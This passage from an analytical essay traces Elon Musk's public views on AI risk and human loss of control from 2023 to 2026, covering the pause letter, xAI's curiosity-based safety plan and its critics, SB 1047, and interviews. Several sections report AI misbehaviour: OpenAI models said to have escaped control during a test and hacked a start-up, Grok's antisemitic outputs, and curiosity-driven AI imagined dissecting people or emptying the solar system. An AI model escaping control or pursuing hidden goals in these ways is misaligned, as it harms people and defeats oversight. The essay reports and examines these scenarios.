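Others doubted a pause could work. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that year to warn about AI, thought the research would happen in China instead. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called pausing a collective action problem, meaning each developer has reason to continue even if all would be better off stopping. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

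No leading laboratory paused. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said six months later that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he counts the Senate hearings that followed as a success. He also rejects the view that superintelligence will inevitably replace humans, and complains of a "disturbing defeatism" among people who hold it.

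### Musk's reasons for signing

On 16 June 2023, at the VivaTech conference in France, Musk said, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause." He had wanted to state for the record that there should be one, according to Mollman (2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). A month later he said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic.

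He explained why he had founded the company at its launch event, an audio broadcast on Twitter on 14 July. He said he had long been reluctant to help create artificial general intelligence (AGI), but that "AGI is going to happen", according to the rough transcript on Readwise. He said he could be either a spectator or a participant, and that a spectator could do little to influence the outcome. Altman had made much the same case to him in 2015 when proposing what became OpenAI.

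Musk also recalled why he had wanted a counterweight to Google. In long conversations about AI safety, Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours his own species, for being too much "on the team of humanity". Musk told the story as a complaint about Page, which suggests that in 2023 he still cared whether the future belonged to people.

Musk could sign the letter and found the company without contradicting himself. A business owner can want a law that binds everyone and still compete until one passes, and Musk had told the US governors in 2017 that no company could stop alone. But the failure of the pause cannot be why he founded xAI, since he registered the company before the letter came out.

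The pause would also have done little to hold back Musk's own company. xAI had no model to stop training, and the letter would have allowed the first version of Grok, released in November 2023, because it was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own tests. Musk therefore had a commercial interest in a pause that held back only the leading companies, although this does not prove that he was insincere. He had also asked for a slowdown in 2017, when he was still on the board of OpenAI and a slowdown would have affected his own project.

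### Truth-seeking AI

Musk presented xAI as a safety plan as well as a business. He told Tucker Carlson that an AI built to seek truth and understand the universe "might be the best path to safety", according to Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*.

Musk argues that an AI whose main goal is to understand the universe will value things for what it can learn from them, and that it can learn an unusual amount from humanity. He said at the launch that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than humanity, and that even Mars, which he loves, is much less interesting than an Earth with people on it. In his view, a curious AI therefore has a reason to let humanity survive, because otherwise it would lose the chance to see what people do next.

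Musk considered this safer than programming an AI with moral rules, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and partly because of what he called the inverse morality problem. A system that has learned a precise description of good behaviour has also learned what the opposite looks like, and a small error might flip it from one to the other. AI researchers call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous double of the video game character Luigi. Musk argued that nobody can flip a system that holds to reality, because physics has no opposite.

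Musk also believed that training an AI to be politically correct amounts to teaching it to lie. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them know about it, and concludes that it should deliver them dead.

In April 2023 Musk compared the relationship between AI and people to that between people and chimpanzees, which he said people respect and would not exterminate, according to The Decoder (2023). In 2018 he had used a similar comparison, to primates in zoos, as a warning. In both versions, the primates survive because a cleverer species lets them, and they have no say in the terms. Truth-seeking AI is therefore more a plan for humans to survive under machines than to control them.

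### Curiosity without care

The main objection came within days of the launch. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that scientists are curious about fruit flies too, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. He argues that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the general principles and then rely on simulations. Even if happy people interested it at first, it would eventually finish studying them and move on to another subject.

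Musk's argument doesn't explain why finding people interesting would lead to caring about them. Curiosity is a reason to keep a specimen, but not to keep it happy or respect its choices. Some experiments even require the researcher to override what the subject wants.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks curious, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. He imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could reach that goal most easily by emptying the solar system, because there would be no atoms left to locate.

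Alexander's third point, the most relevant to loss of control, is that Musk could correct an AI that follows orders but not one whose basic goal is curiosity. He could order the first to be curious, then order it to stop if it started cutting people up. Alexander would get AI to follow instructions first and choose its larger purposes later. He admires Musk's wish not to be a dictator, but notes that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal and could not change it afterward. Alexander also sees little evidence for the Waluigi effect, and argues that if it were real, a curious AI could also flip to the opposite goal and come to prefer boring moon dust to interesting cities.

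*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that keeping people happy, healthy and free would be an inefficient use of resources for a machine whose goal is to produce as many truths as possible. The supplement also describes an episode from 2025, when xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations, and Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". The episode shows that a company can ask for a truthful system and get something quite different, though it reveals little about how a superintelligence would treat people.

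Musk replied to part of this criticism in early 2026, when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would bring only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all much alike, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops. This is a fair answer to the argument from efficiency, at least if the AI values variety as much as Musk supposes. But it does not answer Alexander's point about fruit flies, because an AI could keep learning from a captive population.

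He also conceded that an AI would not necessarily stick to its mission. As a remedy, he proposed what he called debuggers, tools that let engineers trace a mistake or an attempt to deceive to its origin inside the model. This proposal at least addresses the doubt about whether developers can give an AI the goal they intend.

### From a pause to a referee

When Musk launched xAI, he asked for milder oversight than the pause. A regulator would start by gathering facts, as he had suggested since 2017, then propose rules and give companies time to adopt them. He thought this should not slow AGI down much, although a delay of six to twelve months would be worthwhile if it made the technology significantly safer. He expected AGI in about 2029.

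During the same broadcast, he described a recent trip to China, where he had told senior officials that a digital superintelligence "could end up being in charge". He argued that the Communist Party would not want to be subservient to one, and said this argument had resonated with the officials. This warning concerned control of society rather than extinction. He offered it as a reason for governments to act, which suggests he thought they could still affect the outcome.

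He also insisted that each Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, have an off switch built into its hardware that no update from the internet could change, because a robot, unlike a car, can follow a person into a building. Such a switch protects people from a single robot, but it would not help a society that depended too heavily on millions of them to switch them off.

On 2 November 2023, Musk talked with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at the end of the UK AI Safety Summit. He said that regulation "will be annoying" but that "having a referee is a good thing" (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation 'will be annoying'*). Twenty-eight countries, including China, had just signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Musk praised Sunak for inviting China.

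By late 2023 Musk was asking for AI development to be supervised rather than paused. He expected it to continue and had joined it himself. He told Sunak that AI would one day do every job and that the effect would most likely be positive. He also compared AI to a genie that grants wishes and warned that "usually those stories don't end well".

### The California bill

On 26 August 2024, Musk posted that California should "probably" pass SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener, though he described the decision as a "tough call".

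The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down completely. Before releasing a model, they would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

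OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed it a few days after Musk's post, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

In 2017 Rodney Brooks had asked which behaviour Musk wanted a regulation to change, and Musk had no specific answer. Wiener's bill provided one, and supporting it was more likely to burden Musk's own company than signing the pause letter had been. By then xAI was training models on a very large computing cluster in Memphis, and later versions of Grok were likely to fall under the rules. Musk thus continued to support regulation after entering the AI business, at least until the autumn of 2024.

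### Musk's estimates of catastrophe

Musk began to attach numbers to the danger in these years. The table includes one later figure for comparison.

| Date | Occasion | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Fox News interview | Perhaps small, but "not trivial" | "Civilizational destruction" |
| November 2023 | Conversation with Sunak | "Not 0%" | AI "going bad" |
| March 2024 | Abundance Summit, a technology conference | About 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity |
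| October 2024 | Investment summit in Riyadh | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" |
| February 2025 | Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | Annihilation |

At the Abundance Summit, Musk said that he probably agreed with Hinton about the figure, which did not come from a calculation. He added that the likely benefits outweighed the risk. The outcome he describes changes from one occasion to the next, but the number stays about the same. "Goes bad" could include a permanent dictatorship or a ruined economy, so it should be more probable than the end of humanity. He also gave no period for any of these estimates, and a 20% risk over ten years is much more alarming than a 20% risk over a thousand years.

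None of them is an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. If an AI killed everyone on its own initiative, people would first have lost control of it, so a 15% chance of that outcome implies at least a 15% chance of losing control. The chance of losing control could be as high as 100%, because machines could also run society and treat people well in the other 85% of cases. The 15% minimum doesn't hold if "ends humanity" includes people using AI to kill one another. Someone who gives a 20% chance of annihilation can therefore consistently believe that machines will almost certainly be in charge.

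Musk's forecasts of AI's abilities changed more than his estimates of risk. In July 2023 he expected AGI in about 2029. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 and smarter than all humans combined by 2029, as INQUIRER.net's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* reported. Progress was accelerating by the test he had proposed at Stanford in 2015, which was whether one's predictions keep moving closer.

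He also had a financial reason to sound confident. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, notes that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about things he is selling, and that he was then seeking billions of dollars for xAI at a valuation of $18 billion. He was raising money for xAI again when he gave the Riyadh estimate, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*. Fundraising gave him a motive to say that powerful AI was near, but less obviously a motive to tell investors that the product might go badly wrong, so his warnings are somewhat better evidence of his beliefs than his dates are.

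### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 February 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in a California state court. He claimed they had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity, as a non-profit that would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. According to the complaint, OpenAI had in practice become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft, its largest investor.

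The complaint described AGI as a grave threat to humanity and argued that a company seeking profit should not control it. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI did not cover AGI, so Musk's lawyers asked the court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI.

That claim was hard to reconcile with what Musk had said seven months earlier. At the launch of xAI, when GPT-4 was already on the market, he had said that nothing deserved the name AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, such as the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. He had also complained that the most advanced systems produced nonsense when he asked them about rocket engines. Court pleadings are written to win the case, so the claim is poor evidence of what Musk thought about the state of AI.

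Musk's lawsuit also conflicted with his safety argument. He wanted the court to make OpenAI open its research to the public, although he considered the technology potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The demand makes more sense if his main fear was that one company would control AGI, the same fear that led him to help found OpenAI.

OpenAI replied by publishing old emails to show that Musk had known it would need to make money. He withdrew the case in June 2024 and sued again in federal court on 5 August, this time claiming that Altman and Brockman had exploited his worries about AI to get his money and support. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff, and claimed that OpenAI and Microsoft were suppressing competition. The lawsuit now served xAI's commercial interests as well as Musk's stated concern for humanity. The case went to trial in 2026.

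### The four questions at the end of 2024

Musk was less definite about whether machines would end up in control than he had been with Rogan in 2018. In 2023 he said only that a superintelligence "could" end up in charge. He may have softened his wording because he was asking governments to regulate AI and had little reason to tell them they would fail. His forecasts for 2029 were about how intelligent AI would be, not who would govern.

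Musk put the probability of human extinction at 10% to 20% but expected a good outcome overall. He seldom said whether a comfortable life under machines would count as good. In 2016 he had disliked the idea of being a house cat to AI, but his safety plan now relied on an AI that would keep people because they were interesting.

Musk no longer believed that anyone could stop AGI from arriving, but he thought people could make a disaster less likely, a distinction his earlier warnings had not made. He therefore advised regulating every developer and building a truth-seeking AI to compete with the others. The brain implant, his main remedy in 2018, played little part in his case for xAI.

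## 2025 and 2026: Saying that humans will not stay in charge

In 2023 Musk warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence "could" end up in charge. By 2026 he was telling interviewers that it probably would, and sounded fairly cheerful about it.

The public heard some of these remarks out of order. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, recorded a conversation with him in August 2026 and released it in October, after Musk had posted on the same subject. The table therefore lists the date Musk spoke and the release date separately.

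| Occasion | When Musk spoke | When it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the AI model Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Live |
| Remark that AI, not humans, will be in charge | By November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Podcast with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison | By 5 February 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Interview with The Economist | July 2026 | By 23 July 2026 |
| Podcast with Walter Isaacson | 6 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
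| Post on X: "Dario is right" | 12 to 16 September 2026 | At once |
| Bootloader post on X | 5 October 2026 | At once |
| Podcast *God Coded* | By 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

### The launch of Grok 4

On 9 July 2025 Musk presented Grok 4 in a livestream and called it the smartest AI in the world. He asked whether such intelligence would be bad or good for humanity and answered that it would most likely be good. He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Hetzner (2025) gives both quotations in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* and also reports that Musk found the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

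Musk was selling a product that evening, and xAI was still deleting the antisemitic posts that the previous version of Grok had written the day before. He had good reason to sound confident, so his admission that things might go badly is more informative than his prediction that they would go well. He was talking about whether the outcome will be good and how he feels about it, and did not discuss who would be in charge.

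According to press reports from November 2025, Musk said that AI, not humans, will be in charge. He explained his reasons at length about three months later.

### Less than 1% of all intelligence

Musk gave those reasons in a conversation of almost three hours with Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The Irish Times' *Elon Musk met John Collison for a pint. Here’s what happened* (2026) calls the setting a simulation of a bar. Patel released the recording on his podcast on 5 February 2026, and Collison released the same conversation on his, Cheeky Pint, so the two versions count as one statement.

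Patel asked why people would be safer on Mars if AI was the main danger, since Grok would travel there with them. Musk replied that he was not sure AI was the main risk he worried about. He said he wanted intelligence and consciousness, "ideally" including the human kind, to spread into the future. Patel asked whether he meant that the AIs on Mars would carry on even if something happened to the humans, and Musk said, "Yeah." He then called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted to make sure humans were "along for the ride".

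The word "ideally" marks a change from Musk's earlier position. In the argument with Larry Page that he has often retold, Musk insisted that the future had to include people. In February 2026 he still wanted that, but he described a future with only machines as a partial success.

According to Patel's transcript, Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence in perhaps five or six years. He said that if the trend continued, humans would at some point hold less than 1% of all intelligence, but he gave no date for that. When AI equals human intelligence, humans hold half of the total. Their share falls below 1% only once AI exceeds 99 times the human amount, which takes between six and seven more doublings.

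Patel then asked whether a small group of humans would control the AIs in such a civilisation, or whether the two populations would trade. Musk found it "difficult to imagine" that people with 1% of the intelligence would be in charge. He later said that if there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, "it would be foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He gave no argument here that control depends on shares of intelligence.

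Patel suggested that this made Musk in some sense a doomer, someone who expects AI to end in disaster. Musk said he was only trying to be realistic. He said people could still try to give AI the right values, and he thought Grok would care about expanding human civilisation if it kept to its mission of understanding the universe. He cautioned on this point that "these things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," so he hedged more on whether the machines would be kind than on whether they would be in control.

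When Patel pressed him on control, Musk did not repeat his 2018 suggestion to Joe Rogan that people with implants might steer AI together. It is also unclear whether his 1% would include people who had merged with machines. If such people count as AI, part of the disagreement about who will be in charge is about how to define AI.

### The Economist interview

In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, interviewed Musk at a Tesla factory. According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), they recorded the conversation the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its most advanced models had escaped control during a security test and hacked into a start-up, so Musk's remarks were not a response to that incident.

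In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk first guesses that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in "roughly five years" and expects it to be far greater than that sum in ten. He had given Patel the same five-year figure. If "far greater" means that humans have only 1% of total intelligence, AI would have to grow by a factor of about two and a half every year between 2031 and 2036. He also expects an "age of amazing abundance" in which money will not matter, unless something like a world war or a massive pandemic intervenes.

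Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether Tesla would sell its robots or keep them and sell what they produced. Musk said it would be "an exercise in vanity" to think that he would be controlling an AI vastly smarter than himself. She asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. "I think it is unlikely," he answered. He meant that human control was unlikely, since he immediately added that chimpanzees could hardly be in charge of people.

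The Economist gave its clip a title that was firmer than Musk's own words. *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a repost on the discussion site Free Republic, gives the title as "humans will no longer be in control in ten years". Musk had said "unlikely", and the ten years came from Minton Beddoes's question. He had spoken of "the long run" with Patel. He accepted Minton Beddoes's shorter period without objecting, which is weaker evidence of a forecast than if he had suggested it himself.

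Minton Beddoes then read his old statements back to him, including one that people would be pet Labradors at best. "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures," he replied. In 2016 he had said that he did not love the idea of being a house cat, although he was describing the benign scenario then too. His comparison and his expectation have hardly changed, but he minds the prospect less. The Labrador reply was a quick joke, however, and is not enough evidence on its own.

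Minton Beddoes got a similar response when she brought up the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's science fiction novels, where people live in comfort and enormously intelligent machines called Minds run things. Musk recommends the novels as the best picture of a future with AI. Minton Beddoes did not find the Culture appealing, because she thought its humans lacked agency. Musk said that they had agency, "in their small way".

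He was less convincing about the 2023 open letter. He called himself one of many signatories, "like 500 people". The letter had more than 1,000 signatories when it became public, and his name was among the most prominent.

### Whether anyone can stop it

Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he had changed his view. He said that the risk was "not zero" but that his "philosophical conclusion" was to look on the bright side, since he saw no way to stop the momentum of AI and robots. He also said he sometimes thought that perhaps people "probably shouldn't press" a stop button even if they had one, because he considered abundance for everyone the most likely result.

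These are different claims, and the second is newer. In 2018 Musk told Rogan that trying to slow AI down had been futile, but he could still have wished that it had worked. Someone who would not press a working stop button doesn't have that wish. Musk qualified the second claim with "at times", "perhaps" and "probably", so it reads more as a tentative thought than a settled conviction.

Minton Beddoes suggested, in summary, that Musk had decided AI was inevitable and that people should hope for the best. Musk agreed: "Yes, pretty much. Let's enjoy the ride, is my philosophy at this point." A day or so later, Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) ran "AI is inevitable" as a quotation in its headline. "Inevitable" was Minton Beddoes's word, though Musk accepted it and himself called progress "inexorable".

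He also said, "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't." One man with one AI company clearly can't stop it, but later in the same interview Musk said the American and Chinese governments were the ones that could restrict a dangerous model.

Musk avoided the question when Minton Beddoes asked whether he still put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, neither repeating the figure nor withdrawing it. He said the universe will end in a thin, cold soup anyway, so "it really is all about the journey". She pointed out that ten years was sooner than that, and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had the same chance of exploding. He answered that the comparison changes if there is nothing anyone can do, and that people can only try to make the bad outcome less likely.

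Musk also said in the interview that he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a single day, and that he did not believe everything would be wonderful. While discussing his taxes, he said his wealth gave him only the power to direct his companies until AI was "so smart that it's in charge" and such power no longer counted for much.

### The proposal that rivals test each other's models

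Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had just proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI, and Musk said he had talked with Hassabis for a few hours before the proposal came out. Musk recommended a quicker approach, in which the heads of the leading companies would hold a call every week or two about safety and security. Before a company released a model far more capable than existing ones, its competitors would have a week or two to test it. They would have access to the model only over the internet, so they could not easily copy it.

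If the testers found a danger, the developer would be expected to fix it. If the developer refused, the others would alert the American or Chinese government, which could limit the release. Musk wanted Chinese companies to take part. He thought the arrangement should start immediately. When Minton Beddoes said people kept telling her something was needed within six months, he called that a long time.

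In defense of the scheme, he argued that an official who does not work at the forefront of AI will struggle to judge whether a model is safe, while a competitor has both the expertise and an incentive to find faults. He compared the scheme to the American film industry's own system of age ratings. As a recent precedent, he said the White House had acted on the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's model Mythos only because Amazon had found them and telephoned.

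A rival is more eager to find faults than a company testing its own work, which is an advantage of the scheme. But a rival also gains from exaggerating a fault, because each week of delay helps it catch up. When two companies disagree about whether a danger is serious, the government has to decide, and it then needs the expertise that Musk says it lacks. The scheme reduces how often officials must make technical judgements, but they still have to make the hardest ones.

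The review would also begin rather late, in the last week before release. Musk told Minton Beddoes that Anthropic had probably had Mythos ready in February and certainly had something much better by July. Under his plan, a company could use such a model internally for months before any competitor saw it. The review may therefore come too late to prevent accidents like the one in which the OpenAI models broke into the start-up's systems during a test.

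Even if the scheme worked perfectly, it would not keep people in charge in the sense Musk meant. Testers can find out in a week whether a model will help someone build a weapon, but they cannot find out whether a society that relies on thousands of well-behaved models will still be able to do without them in 2036. The scheme makes sense as a way to lower the risk of disaster during the transition to a future that he expects machines to run.

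### The Isaacson interview

*马斯克发出惊人预言* (快科技, 2026), a Chinese technology news item, dates the recording of Musk's conversation with Isaacson to 6 August 2026, about two weeks after the Economist interview came out. The conversation opened Isaacson's podcast *The Builders* on 20 October. Allen (2026) explains in *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* that Isaacson started the series to press the people building AI on its dangers. Allen's preview focuses on government spending, and the fuller accounts of Musk's remarks on control are translations, so they are more reliable for his claims than for his exact words.

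Musk told Isaacson that even supposedly rich people would not control AI and that AI would control itself, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. His view differs from that of people who mainly fear that a few owners will use superintelligence to rule everyone else. He had that fear himself in 2015, when he worried that Hassabis might use AI to create a dictatorship.

Musk also distinguished being in control from wanting to rule. According to 快科技, he thought that a superintelligence might have little interest in governing people, just as people do not usually interfere with chimpanzees in a forest. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a longer and heavily edited translation on the Chinese business site also known as Huxiu, the chimpanzees live in a nature reserve, where people set the boundary and otherwise leave them alone.

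The reserve is the more revealing version of the image, whether it came from Musk or the translator. Chimpanzees in a reserve run their own affairs until someone wants the land for a road, and they have no part in that decision. An AI with no interest in ruling people could likewise decide everything that mattered to them, so humans would not be in control. Daily life might still be freer than under a machine dictatorship, which is presumably why Musk found the idea comforting.

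He conceded that a threat to humanity's survival remained, and repeated that no one person could halt the technology. He also returned to the idea of competitors testing each other's models, giving the example of a rival reporting that it had managed to design a nuclear bomb with the new model. In the Turkish account companies could invite such tests, while in the Chinese one they would have to, so it is unclear whether he meant the tests to be mandatory. 虎嗅网 adds that he thought it would be hard to include Sam Altman's OpenAI because he did not trust Altman. In July he had told Minton Beddoes that he would set personal differences aside for the good of the world.

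### "Dario is right"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry must increase the capabilities of its AI models more slowly. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) traces the episode to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic a few days earlier and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Musk shared the essay on X with the comment "Dario is right."

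The Associated Press treated this as support, reporting on 16 September that Musk "backed the idea of a slowdown" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Musk had also posted, accurately, that he had been "sounding the alarm on AI for a long time".

The endorsement is hard to reconcile with the July Economist interview if everything Musk said there is taken at face value. He said then that all roads seemed to lead to acceleration, and that people should perhaps leave a stop button alone. Someone who believes both has little reason to support a coordinated slowdown. The endorsement is easier to reconcile with the rest of what he said in July, since a slowdown would not stop development altogether, and his own proposal would have delayed individual models until their makers had fixed them.

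Musk took the same position in 2023, when he supported the pause but did not expect it to happen. If he has consistently approved of a slowdown while doubting that anyone will bring it about, his statement about the stop button is the exception, and he had hedged it.

Musk's three-word post does not show how much of Amodei's plan he accepted. Amodei wants government regulation, coordination among democratic countries and eventually some agreement with authoritarian ones. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, with office passes and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to this when Huamani wrote. Musk made no commitment in his post, and in July he had preferred to have competitors, rather than officials, judge a model. The post strongly suggests that he still thought AI was dangerous enough to deserve caution, but it gives little reason to think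 he would accept a particular limit on his own company.

Five weeks before Amodei's essay, Musk told Isaacson that nobody could halt the technology, but listeners did not hear this until October. The release dates therefore give the false impression that he backed a slowdown in September and gave up on it in October.

### The two bootloader posts

Three weeks after the endorsement, Musk wrote the post about spreading superintelligence to the stars. Almost every part of it differs from the August 2014 post.

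| | August 2014 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| His attitude | He hopes it is not so; "Unfortunately" | "a great success condition" |
| Humanity's part | "not just the biological boot loader" | "a biological bootloader" |
| What humanity starts | "digital superintelligence" | "super intelligence", which goes "to the stars" |
| How likely it is | "increasingly probable" | Nothing |
| What becomes of people | Nothing | Nothing |

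Musk's attitude clearly changed, but the absence of the word "just" in 2026 may matter as much. In 2014 he feared that people were only a boot loader. Without "just", the comparison leaves room for people to be other things too. The 2014 post was also a vague forecast, whereas in 2026 he only described what would count as doing well.

Many readers took the second post to mean that machines should replace humanity. Torres reports that they included the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Dean Ball of OpenAI. The metaphor supports this reading, because a boot loader does its job by handing control to another program. Musk also measured humanity's success by what it launches and did not mention how people fare afterwards.

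The phrase "success condition" supports a different reading. Programmers use it for the test that tells them whether a process has done what it was meant to do. Reaching the summit is a success condition for a climber, but that doesn't imply that the climber should die there. On this reading, Musk was saying that if people are a boot loader, superintelligence reaching the stars would mean they had succeeded, and he was not saying whether they should still exist by then.

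The post may also have been a joke, since it reversed his most famous line about AI during an exchange about what to call the technology. That would explain the wording, but it would not make the content insincere, because he had said much the same to Patel in February, seriously and at length. He told Patel that AI should have values that cause intelligence to spread into the universe. He also said that humans should be along for the ride, which he left out in October.

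The interviews therefore support a reading between the joke and the call for replacement. Musk meant that the spread of superintelligence would be a great achievement for humanity. A reader who concludes from this that machines ought to replace people has to add a step that Musk had rejected in February. Ball noticed a further change, however. In a 10 October post that Torres reproduces, he wrote that Musk had recently suggested that AI models have moral patienthood, meaning that how they fare matters morally for their own sake. Someone who believes this has a reason to call a future run by machines a success, even apart from what it does for people.

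### Worship, and a direct question about the bootloader

Early in December, news sites reported that Musk expected people to worship AI. He made the remark in the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from the Jewish magazine Tablet. The episode came out on 1 December 2026, and IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) reported the remark the same day from a preview. The host, Liel Leibovitz, introduced the religious vocabulary by asking about idolatry towards AI.

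Musk thought people were bound to worship AI. "People worship just about anything," he said, according to Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* (2026). He then told an old joke in which researchers build ever cleverer machines and ask each one whether God exists, until the last one answers that he does now. This prediction about people's behaviour doesn't imply that AI will be in control. People have worshipped the sun, which governs nothing, and they could worship an AI that they were still able to switch off.

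A less quoted part of the episode is more relevant to control. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), which appeared on 2 December under the same heading as the site's Isaacson translation, includes an exchange in which Leibovitz asked whether it would be a tragedy or a law of nature if humanity turned out to be a bootloader. Musk answered that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more and that even trillions of people could not compete, but he did not think humans should step aside.

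He reasoned that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while people have at least proved hardy on Earth, so humanity should remain as a last safeguard in case the machines fail. The boot loader comparison fits this argument, perhaps better than he intended, because a real boot loader stays on the computer after handing over control and runs again whenever the system crashes.

The answer goes against the interpretation that the October post was about replacing humans, and it is the closest Musk has come to explaining the post. He gave it after two months of criticism, so he had a motive to sound reassuring. In it, he also values people for their usefulness to something else. He was warmer elsewhere in the episode, where he retold the quarrel with Page, said again that he was on humanity's side, and hoped for friendly guardians like those in Banks's novels, who would help people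 flourish and multiply.

He also added freedom to his list of values for AI, saying that people should defend freedom of action, thought and speech and then find ways to instil these in the machines. He recalled a suggestion from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico years earlier that an AI should aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. This goal is more demanding than curiosity, because it would rule out keeping people in a comfortable enclosure to study them, which a curious AI could do. When discussing the Culture, Minton Beddoes had raised the question of whether people could be free in this sense while machines decided everything important, and Musk had answered "in their small way".

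### The four questions in December 2026

Musk thinks machines will probably end up in control. He calls continued human control "unlikely" within ten years and hard to imagine in the long run. He was slightly more certain in 2018, when he told Rogan that the outcome was "definitely" going to be outside human control, but he now gives rough dates for the growth of AI and makes the claim repeatedly in interviews.

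Musk no longer treats the loss of control as bad in itself. He would still regret a future without people, or one in which the machines treat them cruelly. He expects abundance and has accepted that humans will be to machines what a pet Labrador is to its owner. But he admits that he is terrified on some days, and he has not withdrawn his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster.

Musk believes that nobody can stop superintelligence from arriving and that humans will lose control as a result. He does think people can influence what the machines value and how dangerous the transition is. His support for Amodei suggests that he would also welcome more time if others could arrange it.

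His advice has therefore shifted from how to keep control to how to lose it safely. He says AI companies should build systems that seek truth, stay curious and respect human freedom, and should test each other's models before release. He also says people should spread into space and remain available as a safeguard. When Patel, Minton Beddoes and Leibovitz asked him who would be in charge, he did not mention the brain implant he had once offered as a way for humanity to keep its say.

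## Does it follow that control will be lost? The argument examined

Musk has given his reasons for expecting machines to be in charge piecemeal, over several interviews. Put together, they form an argument with three premises:

1. The total intelligence of machines will vastly exceed that of humans.
2. The much less intelligent cannot control the much more intelligent.
3. Nobody can stop the development that leads there.

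If all three are true, humans will lose control.

### How fast the human share would shrink

Suppose machine intelligence has just equalled total human intelligence, which then stays constant while the machine total doubles at a steady rate. After n doublings, machines have 2^n times as much intelligence as humans, so the human share of all intelligence is 1/(1 + 2^n). That share falls to 1% after about 6.6 doublings, and the machine total reaches a million times the human total after about 20.

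| Doublings after parity | Machine total, in human totals | Human share | Years, doubling every nine months | Years, doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 2.3 | 6 |
| 6.6 | 99 | 1% | 5 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 7.5 | 20 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 0.0001% | 15 | 40 |

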